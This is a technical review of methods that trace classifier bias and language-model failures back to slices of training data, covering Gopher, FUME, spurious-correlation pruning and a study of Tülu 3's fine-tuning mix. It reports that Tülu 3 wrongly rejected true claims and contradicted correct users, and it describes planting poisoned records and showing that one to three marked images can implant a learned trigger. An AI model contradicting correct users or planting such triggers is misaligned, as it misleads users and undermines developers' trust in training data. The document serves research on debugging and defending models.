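Dropping small slices early is safe because an extra condition can only make a slice smaller. The test in step 3 is riskier. If a broad rule covers 20% of the records and removes 40% of the gap, its score is 2.0. A narrower version that covers 10% and removes 36% would score 3.6, but the search discards it because 36 is less than 40. (An illustration in the paper compares the scores instead, which would keep the narrower rule.)

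On a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, the search had 29 candidates with one condition and 13,625 with four. Retraining the model for each candidate would take too long, so Gopher uses second-order influence, which adjusts the ordinary first-order sum to account for the records and curvature lost when the slice is removed.

### Married men and household income

The best-known example uses Adult, a standard dataset of about 48,000 census records, to train a classifier that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Pradhan and colleagues describe a developer who notices that the classifier predicts a low income for an unmarried 34-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree. Tools that explain predictions by input features would show the developer that her sex and marital status mattered most, but not why the classifier had learned to use them.

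The reason is a flaw in the data, which gives household income for married people. More of the married people in the dataset are men. A man with a modest salary may be labeled "over $50,000" because of his wife's earnings, so being a married man correlates with high earnings in the data. Pradhan and colleagues identify husbands who work for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week as a slice with a strong effect on the bias.

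In the experiments, though, several of the top rules describe unmarried women, the other side of the same correlation. For a small neural network, removing divorced or separated women aged 45 or over (6.3% of the records) reduced the gap between men and women by 11.0%. For logistic regression, removing women who had never married (14.3%) reduced it by 19.1%. The classifier learns from these records that unmarried women earn little, but the household-income problem doesn't affect them, so a developer who inspected them for errors wouldn't find it.

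Pradhan and colleagues knew about household income from earlier studies of the dataset. Gopher can only point to records worth examining, and they suggest combining it with information about where the data came from. In one experiment they knew the cause because they had planted malicious records in the training data. A standard outlier detector found none of these records. When they grouped the data using clusters instead of rules and ranked the clusters by estimated influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the planted records.

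In the Adult results, removing everyone who is married, about 47% of the records, eliminates almost all of the bias. Pradhan and colleagues write that this rule is not in the top three because its score is too low. By their formula, however, its score should be close to 1/0.47, or 2.1, which is higher than the top three rules for the neural network, which score between 0.8 and 1.8. A likely explanation is that Gopher ranks rules by estimated influence, and the estimates for this network were much too small.

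### Estimates against retraining

To test the estimates, Pradhan and colleagues removed slices of the German data and retrained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network with ten hidden units. Second-order influence came closest to the retraining results. First-order influence and a third method, which takes a single step of further training without the slice, had larger errors, especially for large slices. Second-order influence was most accurate when removing the slice barely changed the model. On Adult, it greatly underestimated the effects for the neural network.

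For that network, Gopher took about 1,800 seconds to prepare and 56 seconds to find the top three rules, while a single retraining took just over 10 seconds. The estimates therefore save time only when there are more than about 185 candidates. With fewer, a developer could retrain for each one and avoid estimation error.

Pradhan and colleagues retrained the classifier without the records described by each top rule to measure their actual effect. The strongest result was on the German data, where customers aged 45 or over were more likely to be rated good credit risks. Removing women in that age group, who made up 5% of the training data, reduced the gap by 55.2%. On records of police stops in New York, removing the 16.9% of the data covered by the top rule reduced the racial gap in predicted frisks by 25.6%.

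A simpler method, which fits a decision tree to the first-order influence of each record and takes rules from its branches, sometimes did as well as Gopher. Its first rule for the police data removed 27% of the gap using 13.2% of the records. Its third rule for the neural network on Adult removed 11% using 5.9%, which is more per record than any of Gopher's top three rules removed.

### Exact unlearning for random forests

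Influence functions need a model whose loss changes smoothly with its parameters. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, has no such parameters. *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024) adapts the rule search to forests, and *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) presents an expanded version, renamed FUME.

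FUME uses an existing kind of forest from which training records can be removed without retraining the whole forest. The top levels of each tree split the data at random, so deletions rarely affect them. Further down, each branching point stores counts of the records that passed through it. When FUME deletes a slice, it updates the counts and regrows only the branches where a different split has become better.

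This unlearning is statistically exact, meaning the updated forest comes from the same distribution as a forest trained from scratch without the slice. On the German data, the estimated effects were accurate for slices of up to 5% and differed from retraining by up to 25% for slices of 5% to 15%. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, but Surve and Pradhan don't report how much two retrained forests differ.

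These are the top rules for statistical parity among slices of 5% to 15%:

| Dataset | Gap between | Top rule | Share of training data | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | age groups | overdrawn account, many dependants | 5.0% | 97.8% |
| Adult | men and women | men with a bachelor's degree | 11.7% | 51.9% |
| New York police stops | racial groups | women | 6.5% | 100% |
| ACS Income (California) | men and women | private-sector employees working overtime | 14.7% | 27.3% |
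| MEPS (medical survey) | racial groups | cancer diagnosis, no chronic bronchitis | 5.9% | 80.8% |

The police result is hard to believe. In the 2024 version, removing all women eliminated 100% of the racial gap on three measures at once, including statistical parity and equalised odds. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate $t$ and the same false positive rate $f$. If a share $b$ of a group has the positive label, the classifier gives the positive prediction to a share $tb+f(1-b)$ of that group. The difference between two groups is then

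$$(t-f)(b_1-b_2).$$

In the police data, $b$ is 38.3% for one group and 30.2% for the other, so the difference can be zero only if $t=f$. The forest would then be useless, because it would give the positive prediction equally often to people with positive and negative labels. But accuracy fell by only 1.8%, so either the original forest was hardly better than guessing, or opposite gaps cancelled out in the equalised-odds score.

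### Changing records instead of deleting them

Deleting a slice discards every column of its records, though perhaps only one column causes the bias. Gopher can also search for a change to the slice that would reduce the bias. It applies the same change to every record in the slice, such as setting marital status to married, and uses gradient descent to find the most effective change within the values that the columns allow.

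The table compares the two remedies for the top three logistic-regression rules on each dataset.

| Dataset | Share of training data | Bias removed by deleting | Bias removed by changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 5.0% | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| German credit | 6.3% | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| German credit | 5.1% | 14.8% | 5.4% |
| Adult | 9.1% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Adult | 14.3% | 19.1% | 0.6% |
| Adult | 7.6% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
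| Police stops | 16.9% | 25.6% | 14.3% |
| Police stops | 13.0% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Police stops | 7.0% | 8.2% | 13.7% |

Changing the records worked better for three of the nine slices, but clearly better for only one. In the first German case, the change turned women aged 45 or over into men under 45. A demonstration paper, *Generating Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging using Gopher* by Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues (2022), describes a change that narrowed the gap from 19.6 to 11.4 points, also a 42% reduction. It gives the ages the other way round, so one of the papers has probably swapped them.

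Either way, the new records describe people who don't exist. The result is a clue to which columns carry the bias, but it doesn't correct the data. For example, changing divorced people in Adult to married ones adds married people with low incomes, which weakens the link between marriage and high income. It doesn't fix the actual error, which is that the data gives household income in place of personal income.

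In *On the Cause of Unfairness*, Yao and Liu (2023) tried to make such changes more realistic. Their method, Concept Influence for Fairness, estimates what would happen to the bias if one training record $z$ had a different label, group or feature. If $\hat z$ is the altered record, the estimated change in bias is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla F^{\top}H^{-1}\big(\nabla\ell(z)-\nabla\ell(\hat z)\big).$$

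This is an ordinary influence estimate for removing $z$ and adding $\hat z$. If $\hat z$ is empty, it reduces to the estimate for removing $z$ alone.

Changing a person's group in a record is harder than changing the label. Nothing else in the record depends on the label, but a man's record would probably differ from a woman's in other columns too. Yao and Liu train a neural network to turn records from one group into plausible records from the other, then use the original classifier to choose the new label. This last step is a weakness because the classifier is biased. If it favours men, a woman's record that has been turned into a man's will tend to get a favourable label because of that bias.

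They replaced the highest-scoring records and retrained ten times for each setting, on synthetic data, Adult, faces from CelebA, and COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. Bias fell substantially on all the measures they used. Changing labels worked well on the three real datasets but not on the synthetic one, whose labels were all correct. After they added label errors to the synthetic data, changing labels worked there too.

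In another test on Adult, the researchers flipped labels at different rates for different groups, which raised the statistical-parity gap from 16.1% to 49.6%. The method identified the flipped labels much more precisely than random selection, and correcting them made the classifier fairer. This is better evidence of a cause than a successful deletion, because the researchers knew which labels were wrong and corrected them.

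To check the estimates, Yao and Liu removed COMPAS records in batches of 100, starting with the most influential, and retrained after each removal. The estimated and actual effects were roughly linearly related. This test supports the estimates for deleting records, but it doesn't cover the estimates for altering them, which are the new part of the method. The method scores one record at a time, so a developer would still need something like Gopher's search to turn the scores into a slice that can be described.

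### How easily a slice qualifies

FUME's top five rules for the German data describe slices such as skilled employees with modest savings, people with bank instalment plans and women who rent. Each slice covers between 5% and 12% of the data, and deleting any one of them removes between 90% and 98% of the gap. The five reductions add up to 468%, so calling any one slice "the" root cause is misleading.

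The small test set may explain part of this. Judging by the reported percentages, it had only about 200 people, around 80 of them in the smaller age group. The gap was about 10 points, and changing the prediction for one person in the smaller group moves it by more than a point. If the forest rates three-quarters of each group as good risks, the sampling error on the gap is about 6 points, so almost any deletion might bring it close to zero by chance. Surve and Pradhan removed 1,000 random subsets to test their estimates, but they don't report how many would have qualified as causes. Gopher and FUME also choose rules by their effect on the same test data they use to report the result, which favours rules that happened to do well on that data.

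Some of the rules select nearly the same records. For the medical survey, four of FUME's top five rules involve a cancer diagnosis. Removing everyone with cancer reduces the gap by 71.5%, and keeping those who also have chronic bronchitis (about 0.3% of the training data) raises the reduction to 80.8%. This difference is not enough to conclude that bronchitis matters. Gopher's overlap filter would merge such rules, but FUME has no equivalent.

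A slice can also qualify because deleting it changes the balance of labels. Deleting low-income women from Adult a few at a time eventually leaves no women in the training set except those with high incomes, and the classifier then probably favours women. At some point before that, the gap must have been close to zero, and the women deleted up to that point satisfy the definition with a responsibility of nearly 100%, whatever originally produced the bias. Gopher's restriction to short rules makes such a slice harder to find. Surve and Pradhan tested the full deletion on the police data as a baseline, removing everyone in the disadvantaged group with an unfavourable label. This deleted 44.8% of the records and produced a gap in the opposite direction eight times as large as the original.

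Deleting records can seem to reduce bias even when it affects both groups alike. Suppose removing many high earners of both sexes halves the rate of high-income predictions, from 30% to 15% for men and from 10% to 5% for women. The gap falls from 20 points to 10, so the slice has a responsibility of 50%, but men are still three times as likely as women to get the favourable prediction. A useful control, which neither group of researchers reports, would be to delete random records with the same mix of sexes and labels.

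FUME's best rule for Adult also depends on the measure of fairness. The best rule for statistical parity removes 52% of the gap, the one for equalised odds removes 96%, and the one for predictive parity removes only 2%. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness to investigate before looking for its cause.

Reducing bias may also reduce accuracy. Gopher's ranking penalises large slices partly for this reason, but it doesn't measure accuracy directly. In the FUME experiments, removing the records matched by the top German rule lowered accuracy by 3.4%, while removing men with bachelor's degrees from Adult raised it by 1.5%.

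On Adult, however, the test labels include household incomes, just as the training labels do. A classifier that stopped treating married men as high earners could therefore lose accuracy on this test set while predicting personal income better. Measuring that improvement would require test records with each person's own income.

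## Which members of a spurious group carry the correlation

Deleting a whole slice treats all its members alike. But if a classifier associates eyeglasses with men, the association may come from only some of the men in glasses, and the rest may be harmless. Jain and colleagues' work on D3M suggested that relatively few images drive worst-group errors. Other researchers have tested this more directly. They choose which training examples contain a spurious feature, or which of those examples to delete, and then retrain the model.

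### A mark on one to three images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measured how few examples can create a spurious correlation. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a clothing-image dataset, each with at least 50,000 training images. In each dataset, they chose a target class and added the same pattern, either a small mark or random noise over the whole image, to $n$ random images of that class. They trained five networks with different seeds for each value of $n$, starting at $n = 0$.

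To measure a network's reliance on a pattern $m$, they added it to the test images and checked whether the predicted probability of the target class, $f_c$, went up. The spurious score is the share of test images for which it rose by more than 0.1:

$$\text{score}=\Pr_x\left[f_c(x+m)-f_c(x)>0.1\right].$$

With the strongest noise pattern, one to three marked images were enough to raise the score significantly on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. Accuracy on unmarked test images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, so an ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the problem.

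The finding that three images are enough comes from a very conspicuous pattern. Fainter and smaller patterns needed more images. Across the seven patterns, the correlation between a pattern's size and its average score was between 0.84 and 0.98. The type of network also mattered, as fully connected networks learned a small mark from fewer than 100 images, while the ResNets didn't learn it.

They also tested natural backgrounds, with photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn or dim light. They removed one context from the training set, then put back a few photographs of a single class in that context. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs made the network assign significantly more of the other objects in that context to that class. Wang and colleagues marked every X-ray in one class in their bone-age experiment, so it couldn't show how few marked images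 are enough.

### Why so few images can be enough

Yang and colleagues analysed a simplified version with two equally common classes and a linear model that should output 1 for the target class and −1 for the other. A share $\gamma$ of the target class carries the mark. Solving their equations for small $\gamma$ gives the amount by which the mark raises the model's output:

$$L\approx r\,\frac{q}{1+q},\qquad q=\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda}.$$

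Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the part of the input where the mark appears, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. The factor $r$ is the gap between the correct output of 1 and the output that the genuine features produce on their own. (The approximation printed in the paper has the size of the mark in one place where the paper's own equations give the size of the genuine feature.)

A large mark in a part of the input that varies little makes $q$ large even when $\gamma$ is tiny. If $\lVert m\rVert^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ is 10,000 and one target image in a thousand carries the mark, then $q=5$ and $L=0.83r$. The mark has already closed most of the gap, so marking more images adds little.

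The factor $r$ also suggests that it matters which images carry the mark. If an image's genuine features already produce nearly the right output, the mark can reduce the error only slightly.

### Deleting the marked images without retraining

Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the correlation from networks whose training data included 3 to 100 images marked with the strongest noise pattern. They gave two approximate deletion methods the exact list of marked images. One continued training on the remaining data for 70 epochs, the same length as the original training. The other used group influence to estimate the parameters of a network trained without the marked images.

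Neither worked. On all three datasets, the spurious scores after deletion were about the same as before. Networks trained from the start with no marked images had clearly lower scores, so the reliance did come from those images. (Those networks trained on the unmarked originals instead of leaving the images out, but for at most 100 images the difference should be negligible.)

The linear model may explain why group influence fails. The straight-line estimate of the reduction in $L$ is only $L/(1+q)$. With $q=5$, it predicts that $L$ will fall from $0.83r$ to $0.69r$, although retraining would bring it to zero. The estimate is too small because the marked images supply five-sixths of the curvature in their direction, the same cause as with Koh and colleagues' duplicated examples.

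Further training probably fails because the remaining images don't contain the mark and the network already fits them well, so their loss does little to weaken its response to the mark. Stronger weight decay during the original training reduced the scores but didn't eliminate the correlation.

A developer who used either method in place of retraining would have wrongly concluded that the images causing the problem were harmless. An approximate deletion that changes nothing is therefore very weak evidence that the deleted data was harmless. Some other methods have better support. GUDA's unlearning often identified the same most important class as retraining did, and the forests in FUME allow statistically exact deletion. Yang and colleagues recommend planted marks as a routine check on deletion methods, which a developer could run before trusting an approximation on a real slice.

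### The same mark on easy and hard images

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested whether it matters which images carry the spurious feature. They first trained a network on unaltered CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and scored the difficulty of each training image by the size of its error,

$$d(x)=\lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2,$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ is the true label in the same form. They then added a line through the centre of 100 images from one class, which is 2% of the class. In one condition these were the 100 easiest images, and in the other the 100 hardest. After training new networks, they added the same line to test images from a second class and counted how many the networks assigned to the first.

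The networks misclassified nearly all of the test images when the line was on the hardest images, but almost none when it was on the easiest, even when the line was wider. With the line on the easiest images, the networks relied on it early in training but stopped as training converged. In repeat experiments with groups of 100 images of intermediate difficulty, reliance on the line grew faster than difficulty did.

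They found a similar difference in text. They removed every MultiNLI example with a negation word, then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictory pairs.

| Pairs with "never" added | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 67.4% |
| 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
| 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

The two conditions have the same number of altered examples, the same label and the same added word, so the 54-point difference must come from which examples contain the word. Adding it to the easy examples still causes a 12-point drop, so Mulchandani and Kim overstate their result when they conclude that examples with simple genuine features don't contribute to spurious correlations.

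The hardest examples may also be hard partly because some are mislabelled. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) corrupted some labels in three datasets and found that the affected examples tended to rank among the hardest, both by the score used here and by another common score. If some of the 100 hardest "contradictions" are really neutral pairs, adding "never" to them directly trains the model to call neutral pairs with "never" contradictory, which is the error the test counts. Checking the 100 labels by hand would show how much this matters.

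### Deleting men in glasses from CelebA

Planting a mark shows which examples can create a correlation. Mulchandani and Kim also tested which examples sustain one already in the data. They trained a gender classifier on 5,000 women without glasses, 2,500 men with glasses and 2,500 men without. The classifier failed on women with glasses in the test set. They ranked the men with glasses in the training set by difficulty, deleted some of either the hardest or the easiest, and retrained.

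Deleting the hardest 10% substantially raised accuracy on women with glasses and hardly affected overall accuracy. Deleting the easiest didn't help, even when they deleted 97%. By their counts, 2,250 men in glasses remained in the first case and only 75 in the second. The 75 hard photographs were enough to keep the correlation going, while the 2,250 easier ones were not. (The main text says that the deleted 10% makes up 1% of the training set, but 250 of 10,000 images is 2.5%.)

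Deleting from the easy end is a good control, since it removes the same number of images, with the same label and spurious feature. A third condition that deleted random men with glasses would also have been useful, because it would have shown how much of the improvement requires finding the hard images.

### Pruning without knowing who wears glasses

In practice a developer may not know which images contain the spurious feature. Methods such as Just Train Twice infer it from early mistakes, since a network that relies on a strong spurious feature quickly learns the images that fit it and gets the others wrong. In this CelebA task the signal is weaker, and Mulchandani and Kim found that early mistakes didn't separate men with glasses from men without. They propose a procedure that doesn't try to separate them:

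1. Train a network on all the data for a few epochs (ten for CelebA).
2. Compute the difficulty score of every training image.
3. Rank the images within each class, so that a generally difficult class doesn't lose more than its share.
4. Delete the same percentage of the hardest images from every class.
5. Train a new network on the rest.

Deleting the hardest images in each class works if images with the spurious feature are spread evenly over the range of difficulty, because the deleted images then include the hard ones that carry the feature. It also removes many hard images that don't carry it. Deleting a small fraction in this way improved accuracy on women with glasses. In a second test, on a 15-class set of ImageNet pictures, the model mistook dog sleds for skis, which tend to appear with the same snow, trees and people. Deleting the hardest images, between 4% and 20% of the training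 set, reduced this error too.

When the spurious signal is strong, the procedure would delete the wrong images. In a CIFAR-10 test with a strong planted mark, almost all the marked images moved into the easier half of the ranking, so the hardest images were mostly unmarked ones, which a developer would want to keep. For Waterbirds and MultiNLI, the procedure therefore uses group labels and deletes hard examples only from groups that fit the correlation, such as waterbirds on water.

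| | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, after pruning | Average, ordinary training | Average, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.8% | 90.9% | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 75.9% | 82.8% | 81.1% |

GroupDRO still does better on MultiNLI. The deletions tested were also much larger than the "handful" of examples in the paper's main claim, ranging from 25% to 75% on Waterbirds and from 20% to 33% on MultiNLI.

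On Waterbirds, they also pruned until both classes were the same size. The training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so this requires deleting at least 2,569 landbirds on land. Those deletions raise the share of landbirds that appear on water from 5% to at least 17%, which would weaken the correlation no matter which landbirds on land they deleted. To show that the gain came from choosing birds by difficulty, they would need to compare it with the gain from deleting random birds from the same groups.

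### Separate scores for the bird and the background

Fazla and Hashemi provide something close to that comparison in their June 2026 paper on memorisation-guided de-biasing. To tell a difficult bird from an unusual background, their method computes two scores, without group labels:

1. Train a first network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, give more weight to the images with the lowest loss, which makes the network rely even more on the background.
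2. Freeze it and train a second network whose output is added to the logarithm of the first network's probabilities. The second network has to supply what the background can't predict, which is mostly information about the bird.
3. Average each image's loss over the training of each network. The first average measures how poorly the background predicts the label, and the second measures how difficult the bird is.
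4. Cluster the images by their losses in the first network, and keep those that seem to go against the correlation, up to the number of images wanted.
5. Fill the remaining places with images that fit the correlation. If the developer is keeping at least 40% of the data, choose those with the easiest birds. Otherwise, sample evenly from easy to difficult.

The averages are a proxy for memorisation, meaning how much a network needs an example in its training set to classify it correctly. To test the separation, another network was trained on the backgrounds alone. Its losses had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the background scores, compared with 0.57 for a network trained on the birds alone.

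An ordinary network trained on the selected 10% of Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% on the full dataset. (The paper's text gives the gain as 11.33 points in one place and 10.44 in another, but its table implies 10.76.) Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The worst-group gain probably has little to do with which waterbirds on water the method kept. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, and the two minority groups total 240, so they could make up half of the selection. Keeping all 240 minority images and choosing the rest at random did just as well, with a worst-group accuracy of 92.7%.

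The results for larger subsets are more relevant to hard examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy for two methods when 60% of the data remains. One uses the true group labels to keep every minority image and fills the rest of the subset with random majority images. Fazla and Hashemi's method fills the rest with the majority images that have the easiest genuine features.

| Dataset | Random majority images | Easiest majority images |
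|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Coloured MNIST (digit and colour) | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 75.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B (cars, city or country background) | 72.8% | 80.4% |

Dropping difficult examples beat dropping random ones on three of the four datasets, even though the method had to infer the groups. This supports Mulchandani and Kim in settings where the spurious signal is strong. The comparison is imperfect because the inferred minority cluster may include majority images with atypical backgrounds, which would also weaken the correlation.

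### Images whose predicted class changes under blur

Kumar uses a blur to find minority images. In the August 2026 Waterbirds experiment, the blur changed the predicted class for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

Kumar attributes the difference to memorisation, but blur might also have a simpler effect. It removes fine detail from the bird and leaves the background colours, so a network that normally recognises a waterbird on land by its bill would have only the land to go on. Altering the background and leaving the bird sharp would help separate the two explanations.

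The method keeps every training image. It splits each class by whether the image's prediction changed, then samples equally from the four resulting sets during retraining.

Because there are so many majority images, they make up 293 of the 462 flagged images, despite their low rates. Kumar argues that giving them extra weight does little harm, but they also take up places that minority images would otherwise fill. The published rates imply these shares of the images drawn in retraining:

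| Group | Share of original data | Share after rebalancing | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | about 13% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | about 9% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |

With the true groups, both shares would be 25%. Landbirds on water gained only 3 points, probably because two-thirds of the flagged landbirds were on land. All these figures come from one dataset and one seed, and Kumar didn't test other amounts of blur.

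### Which examples to remove and which to reweight

The three methods agree about examples that go against the correlation, at least when the signal is strong, but they treat hard examples that fit it differently:

| Method | Against the correlation | Fits it, hard | Fits it, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulchandani and Kim, with group labels | keep | delete | keep |
| Fazla and Hashemi | keep | delete if at least 40% of the data remains | keep or sample |
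| Kumar | more weight | more weight if blur changes the prediction | less weight |

Kumar's method gives a landbird on land about nine times the weight if blur changes the network's prediction. If these birds are hard to recognise, the method emphasises the images that Mulchandani and Kim would delete. But the network may instead be relying on the bird and not the background in these images, and then the extra weight would help. Computing Fazla and Hashemi's bird score for the 293 flagged majority images would show which case is more common.

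The sharper conflict is over deleting the hardest examples by a single score, and signal strength explains much of it. Fazla and Hashemi show that, early in training, the loss on examples that go against the correlation rises if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and genuine features and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples that fit the correlation. Their proof assumes a very wide network and a simple model of the data. In Waterbirds $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the background needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the bird. In the CelebA task, men with glasses and women without make up 7,500 of the 10,000 images. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, glasses would have to be twice as strong as the genuine signs of gender. "Hardest" therefore tends to mean "against the correlation" in Waterbirds, while in CelebA it can include plenty of men in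 glasses.

The Waterbirds results fit this account. Fazla and Hashemi ranked images by difficulty, using the same kind of single score as Mulchandani and Kim, and kept 10% of the data. Worst-group accuracy was 39.9% with the easiest images, 62.2% with a random selection and 88.1% with the hardest.

The amount of data kept also matters. On UrbanCars-B, where $\alpha$ is also 0.95, keeping the hardest 10% of images gave 28.5%, compared with 51.1% for a random 10%. But keeping the hardest 20% gave 62.5%, compared with 56.0% for a random 20%. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) tested five scores and five selection rules on ten datasets and found that robustness depends strongly on the score, the rule and the size of the subset.

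"Signal strength" also combines how easily a network learns a feature with how often the feature accompanies the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a simple spurious feature dominates a more complex genuine one in a two-layer network when the correlation is as strong as possible. The noise pattern in Yang and colleagues' experiments appeared in as few as one to three images, so it barely correlated with the label across the dataset, but it was easy to learn and networks learned it anyway. A condition based on the whole dataset's correlation early in training can't explain that, but the gap $r$ left by the genuine features might.

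A direct test would vary the strength of one spurious feature in one dataset and delete hard, easy and random carriers at each strength. Mulchandani and Kim already have two suitable versions of CIFAR-10, in which the planted line makes the model misclassify 58.0% and 13.8% of the relevant test images. They report how difficulty is distributed in each version, but not the effect of deleting the hard carriers.

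## Tracing Tülu 3's errors to parts of its fine-tuning data

In post-training, developers take a language model that can already continue text and teach it to answer people by training it on examples of good replies. The examples come from many separate datasets, such as one for mathematics, one for coding and one for refusing harmful requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns accidental features of each dataset along with the intended lesson. If most formally worded questions come from a coding dataset, the model may treat formal wording as a request for code. This is a spurious correlation like the one between gender and age in CelebA, but it links a feature of the question to a way of responding rather than to a label.

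They studied Tülu 3, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with all its training data. The first stage of its post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) counts 939,344 examples in this stage, from more than 20 sources.

### Searching for failures

Murray and colleagues found failures with a search tool called SURF, which needs only a description of an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF combines up to five short descriptions of prompts, for example "The query is in Russian". One language model writes a prompt that fits them all, the model under test answers it, and a third model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Prompt descriptions that lead to high scores get more weight in the next round. A run has up to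 20 rounds of about 360 prompts.

The search returned 75 prompts for each behaviour. Tülu 3 contradicted the user without good reason on 85% of the prompts found for that behaviour, and wrote unnecessary code on 47% of those found for the other. Commercial models from late 2025 had similar faults. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

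Because SURF selects for failures, these percentages don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use. But the failures were repeatable. The researchers reworded each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. Failure rates were mostly in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than with the original wording.

### How TURF traces a reply

A second tool, TURF, looks for the training data behind a failure:

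1. A language model describes every training query with ten short attributes, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and every training response with ten more.
2. TURF turns the attributes into embeddings and sorts the query attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same thing.
3. For a faulty reply, one language model lists ten attributes without knowing what was wrong with it. Another, which does know, picks the three most responsible for the failure.
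4. For each of these three, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
5. It counts how often each query cluster appears among the queries that go with those responses.
6. It compares these counts for the attributes of the failing prompt. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In one example, a user asked the model to explain mergesort in ten words or fewer, without code, and it gave a long answer with code. Of the 1,000 matches, 847 had queries that mentioned a programming concept and 312 had queries that mentioned Python, so the mention of a programming concept was the suspected trigger.

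TURF measures resemblance and co-occurrence, not influence. It uses no gradients and trains no models. Its only inputs are the training data and one prompt with its reply, so it would name the same trigger even if the reply came from a model that had never trained on this data.

The count also doesn't reflect how common the attribute is in the rest of the data. Suppose 100,000 of 940,000 training responses contain code, and 83% of those answer a formally worded query. If 2% of the other queries are formal, then 83% of all formal queries get code, and formal wording is a strong cue. If half of the other queries are formal, only about 17% of formal queries get code, and the cue is weak. TURF's count would be about 830 out of 1,000 in both cases. Dividing each count by the cluster's frequency in the whole dataset would distinguish the two cases.

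### Formal words, Ai2 and LaTeX

Tülu 3 sometimes answered questions about language with code when the questions were elaborately worded. TURF gave "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. That count lacked a comparison, but Murray and colleagues provided one for the word "elucidate". It appears about 2,000 times in the fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset, so the word does predict code in the training data.

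Tülu 3 also credited Ai2 with other companies' models. The fine-tuning data has 220 examples that teach the model who made it, about one in 4,300. TURF's count was 212, close to the maximum possible with so few relevant examples. The researchers note that Anthropic announced Claude nine months before Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff, so the model's training data probably included who made Claude. Yang and colleagues found that image classifiers could learn a conspicuous mark from one to three images, so 220 consistent examples could plausibly be enough to cause this error. Adding examples that credit other models to their real makers would be a better remedy than deleting the 220, because without them Tülu 3 would no longer learn who made it.

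The third case involves LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. The mathematics dataset numinamath makes up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data, and 65% of its responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses it sometimes makes up the program's output.

LaTeX appears in 23% of numinamath's prompts but only 0.07% of those in the other mathematics datasets. Even if those datasets were five times as large as numinamath, about 98% of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX would come from numinamath. LaTeX is therefore a strong cue that a mathematics prompt came from numinamath, although a count like TURF's might be only about 230 out of 1,000.

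To test the cue, the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell, because the output it invented was often wrong. The problem persisted after later training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

In a similar experiment, the researchers reformatted 1,500 logical reasoning questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, which ask for short answers such as "YES". Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter, often a single word with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed, so it is unlikely that the new format just made the questions harder. However, Qwen2 differs from Tülu 3 in both pretraining and post-training. A version of Llama 3.1 with different post-training would have been a better comparison.

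Changing the prompts shows which cue sets off a behaviour, but not which training examples taught the model to respond to that cue. The researchers didn't retrain Tülu 3 to find out in any of these cases.

### Retraining with different inventor questions

They did retrain the model for another failure. CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts in the Tülu 3 mix, trains the model to push back against users and reject false premises. In about 250 of its examples, the response rejects a false claim about an invention, such as the premise of a question asking when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't invented it.

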